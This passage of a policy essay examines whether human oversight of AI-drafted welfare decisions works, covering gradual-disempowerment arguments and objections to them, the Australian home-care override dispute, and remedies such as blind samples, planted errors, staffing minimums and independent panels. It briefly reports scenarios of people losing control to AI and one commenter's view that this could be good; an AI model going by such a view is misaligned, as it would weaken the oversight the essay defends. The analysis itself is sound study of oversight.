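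Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have less reason to respond to citizens if AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue. Elections and oversight boards could continue while losing much of their influence, and people who review AI systems might need more AI to understand them. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Organisations that insist on close human oversight would be slower and more expensive than their rivals, so they would come under pressure to give it up.

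In a benefits agency, five people who sign AI-drafted decisions have much less leverage than a thousand caseworkers, who can use their discretion, warn a journalist or go on strike. In New Zealand, the trade union PSA (2026) accuses the government of cutting 8,700 public service jobs in the hope that AI will fill the gap, just after parliament passed a law that opens the way to automated welfare decisions. The union has an interest in keeping those jobs, but its objection also concerns who will be left in the public service to notice mistakes.

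People could begin to lose control while they still appear to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams are faster, they may win even when their work reflects human values less well. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a theoretical loop in which institutions bypass human judgement because it is expensive, and people then lose the ability to exercise it, which makes bypassing them look even more reasonable.

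Kulveit and colleagues list laws requiring human oversight as a possible remedy, but expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence, but questions whether political leaders and heads of AI companies would lose it too, unless the AI were misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its users did not share. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, and that society could respond as problems appeared.

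One reply is that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Officials do many things in the British king's name that he does not decide. But the example also supports the critics, because English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, which were plain for everyone to see.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it down. They depict a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people usually organise against changes that hurt them. Matthew Barnett makes a more radical objection in a comment on a forum post by Kulveit (2025). He suggests that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, and compares it with the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. But aristocrats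 lost power to other people, whose interests plainly counted, and it is less clear whose interests a loss of human power would serve.

The Australian dispute gives Jedlička some support. Within about eight months of the override's removal, assessors and older people had enough political backing for the Senate to pass a bill restoring it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae then promised human oversight of contested decisions, but the lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it. The campaign also relied on assessors who had met the older people and could see that the results were wrong. An agency that had replaced its assessors would have had fewer such witnesses.

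The disagreement about whether *everyone* would lose power matters less for the right to a human decision. That right has already failed if claimants cannot get anyone to read a physiotherapist's note, even if ministers and software companies remain in control. The failure need not be permanent, because a parliament can still hire reviewers or restore an override. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain influence.

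### Repairing the checkpoint

Crootof and colleagues warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness, although the combination creates its own problems. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state why the human is there and then regulate the whole system, drawing on experience with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

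An official who is there to correct errors needs the original medical file. One who is there to take responsibility needs the power to change the outcome. If she is there to slow the agency down, a limit on how many cases she may sign each day might be enough. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. The final Act does somewhat better, because it requires deployers to give overseers training, authority and support.

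Planted errors and blind samples address the loss of skill and the errors that arise before an official signs. The agency could remove an important note from some summaries and see whether officials find it in the original file. This would test more than planting a wrong recommendation, which officials can sometimes spot from the screen alone.

For a blind sample, officials would decide a random 2% of claims by reading the full file, without the summary or the draft. With a million claims and 45 minutes per sampled claim, this would take about nine extra reviewers. If officials took turns, they would also keep practising the work they are supposed to supervise. The audit of default judgments in Los Angeles showed that full rereading can find mistakes that routine review missed. But somebody would have to talk to the warehouse worker to find the mistake in his case, because a blind reader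 would still see his "yes" on the form.

A minimum review time addresses thin staffing, and some evidence supports it, since people in the pathology experiment relied more on AI advice under time pressure. Timing each file would be easy to evade, because an official can leave a file open without reading it. It would be better to tie the minimum to the budget. A law could require one full-time reviewer for every 6,400 decisions a year, which allows 15 minutes each, and oblige the agency to reduce its caseload or postpone decisions when posts are vacant. Postponement would harm people who need the money now, so the agency would also have to make provisional payments.

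Published override rates become useful when the agency also publishes the results of its blind samples. Suppose officials change 0.5% of drafts, and the blind sample suggests that 6% of signed decisions are wrong. Even if every change corrected an error, the officials caught only about one error in thirteen.

The best answer to the moral crumple zone is to put the burden of proof on the institution. Green, the critic of human oversight policies, proposed that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it and provide evidence that any planned oversight works, running experiments if no evidence exists. The Australian tool would have failed that requirement because, according to Aged Care Guide, the government never trialled it before introducing it. Such evidence is easier to produce for a miscalculated income than for a judgement about who can work, because competent people disagree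 about the right judgement.

The rule could also apply to individual cases. If the warehouse worker shows that the official never opened his medical file, the agency would have to prove that a person considered it or else decide the claim again. The agency holds the logs, so it can prove this more easily than he can. If it cannot, the blame falls on the organisation that set the official's workload.

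Independent panels could examine the collective decisions that individual appeals do not reach, such as the wording of the form or the triage cut-off. Democracies already divide officials' powers, limit their terms and let courts review their decisions, to limit the damage that careless or self-interested officials can do. Political theorists call this institutionalised distrust, and argue that it gives people better grounds for trusting the institution. A panel on the benefits system could have three members with different backgrounds, serving fixed terms and appointed by neither the agency nor its software supplier. They would read a random sample of original files without AI, which would reduce the risk that every reviewer relies on the same model.

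These safeguards can conflict. Members who rotate often are harder to capture but have less time to learn how the system works, and groups sometimes amplify their members' mistakes. There is little direct evidence about such panels in benefits agencies. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts, shows that an outside panel can reverse the result of a partly automated process. In 2022, for example, it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police. But the board decides individual appeals, whereas a benefits panel would need the power to have the form rewritten or the triage software switched off.

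A government can still underfund a panel or cut the number of reviewers. It would meet less resistance if the agency had already replaced the caseworkers who could explain the panel's purpose to the public.
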